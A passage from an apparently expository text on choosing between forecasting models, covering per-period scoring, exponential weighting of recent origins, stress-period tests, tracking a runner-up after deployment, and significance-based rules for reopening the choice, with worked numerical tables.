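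Even a direct comparison would need more outcomes. If two methods had normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 10 and 15 points, an error of 16 points, as on Cybench, would be only 1.4 times as likely under the less accurate method. An outcome that falls inside a wide interval is also weak evidence. The interval for when agents would match the experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so a forecaster with little skill could easily have given an interval that contained the right date.

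### Precautions and their costs

#### Results by period

The easiest precaution is to report each candidate's error by period as well as overall, because this needs no new forecasts. But averages over shorter periods are noisier, so even a good candidate will usually lose some of them. If one candidate has a 70 percent chance of beating another in each of six independent periods, it has only a 12 percent chance of winning all six. A change in which candidate is more accurate deserves more attention if it lasts and has a plausible cause, such as the end of an upward trend in the series.

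#### More weight on recent origins

Giving recent origins more weight reduces the bias from old conditions but makes the comparison noisier. A common scheme multiplies the weight by a factor λ for each step back in time. With many origins, the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) origins, which is 39 for λ = 0.95 and 19 for λ = 0.9.

Suppose a backtest has 100 origins, and the loss differences between two candidates are independent across origins with a standard deviation of 4. The table gives the typical error in estimating the difference at the latest origin, first if the true difference is constant and then if it drifts by 0.02 per origin.

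| Weights | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Equal weights are best if nothing changes and worst if the difference drifts. Moderate weighting is a reasonable compromise here, and the strongest weighting is never the best.

Epidemic forecasts show the same drawback. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, weights based on accuracy over only a few weeks did no better than equal weights, and sometimes did worse. *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* reports that weighting by accuracy beat equal weights, but that results using only the last two months did not differ significantly from those using the whole record. The tester should fix λ in advance, as with the backtest's other settings.

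#### Stress periods

A tester can also score the candidates separately on unusual periods, such as a recession or a pandemic. Suppose A has an average error of 10 in normal months and 60 in a crisis, while B has 11 and 30. B has the lower average error overall if more than one month in 31 falls in a crisis. Nobody can estimate the share of crisis months that precisely from a few decades of data. The harm from an error may also grow faster than its size, which would favour B even if crises were rarer.

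The next crisis may not resemble the last one, and a tester who knows what happened in 2020 can easily build a model that handles that period. Stress periods are therefore better for ruling out a candidate with unacceptable errors than for choosing between two whose errors are acceptable.

#### The runner-up and a rule for reopening the choice

After deployment, the forecaster should keep running the runner-up and the naive forecast alongside the winner, and save all three sets of forecasts before the outcomes arrive. This usually requires little more than extra computing time, and it gives a fair comparison under current conditions. If people act only on the winner's forecasts, however, those forecasts may change the outcomes, so the comparison is not quite fair.

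Without a rule set in advance, a forecaster may switch after one bad month or keep making excuses for a model that has stopped working. One possible rule is to compare the two candidates every quarter and reconsider the choice if the runner-up was significantly better. Suppose each quarter has 13 independent weekly differences with a standard deviation of 4. The false alarms in the table are calculated for equally accurate candidates, and the last column is calculated for a runner-up that has become better by 2.

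| Significance level | Chance of a false alarm within three years | Chance of detecting the reversal each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 46% | 56% |
| 1 percent | 11% | 30% |

The looser rule takes just under two quarters on average to detect the reversal, and the stricter rule takes a little over three. If reopening the choice only requires rerunning a backtest, false alarms do little harm and the looser rule is better. If it requires halting an automated ordering system, having fewer false alarms may justify the stricter rule's longer delay.

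The winner's own error needs a separate limit, because if all the candidates get worse together, comparing them won't show it, and the planner will still need more spare stock. The forecaster can also monitor the inputs, which arrive before the outcomes. Xue used this kind of check to reduce a model's learned adjustments whenever its inputs moved together in a way that was rare in the training data. An unusual combination of inputs is a reason to look more closely rather than to switch models, because the forecasts may not have become worse.

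When an alarm occurs, the forecaster should rerun the backtest on all the candidates with the new data included. Switching immediately to the model that did best in the last few weeks would repeat the mistake of the COVID-19 case forecasts, where the model that had predicted the rise gained weight just before the peak.
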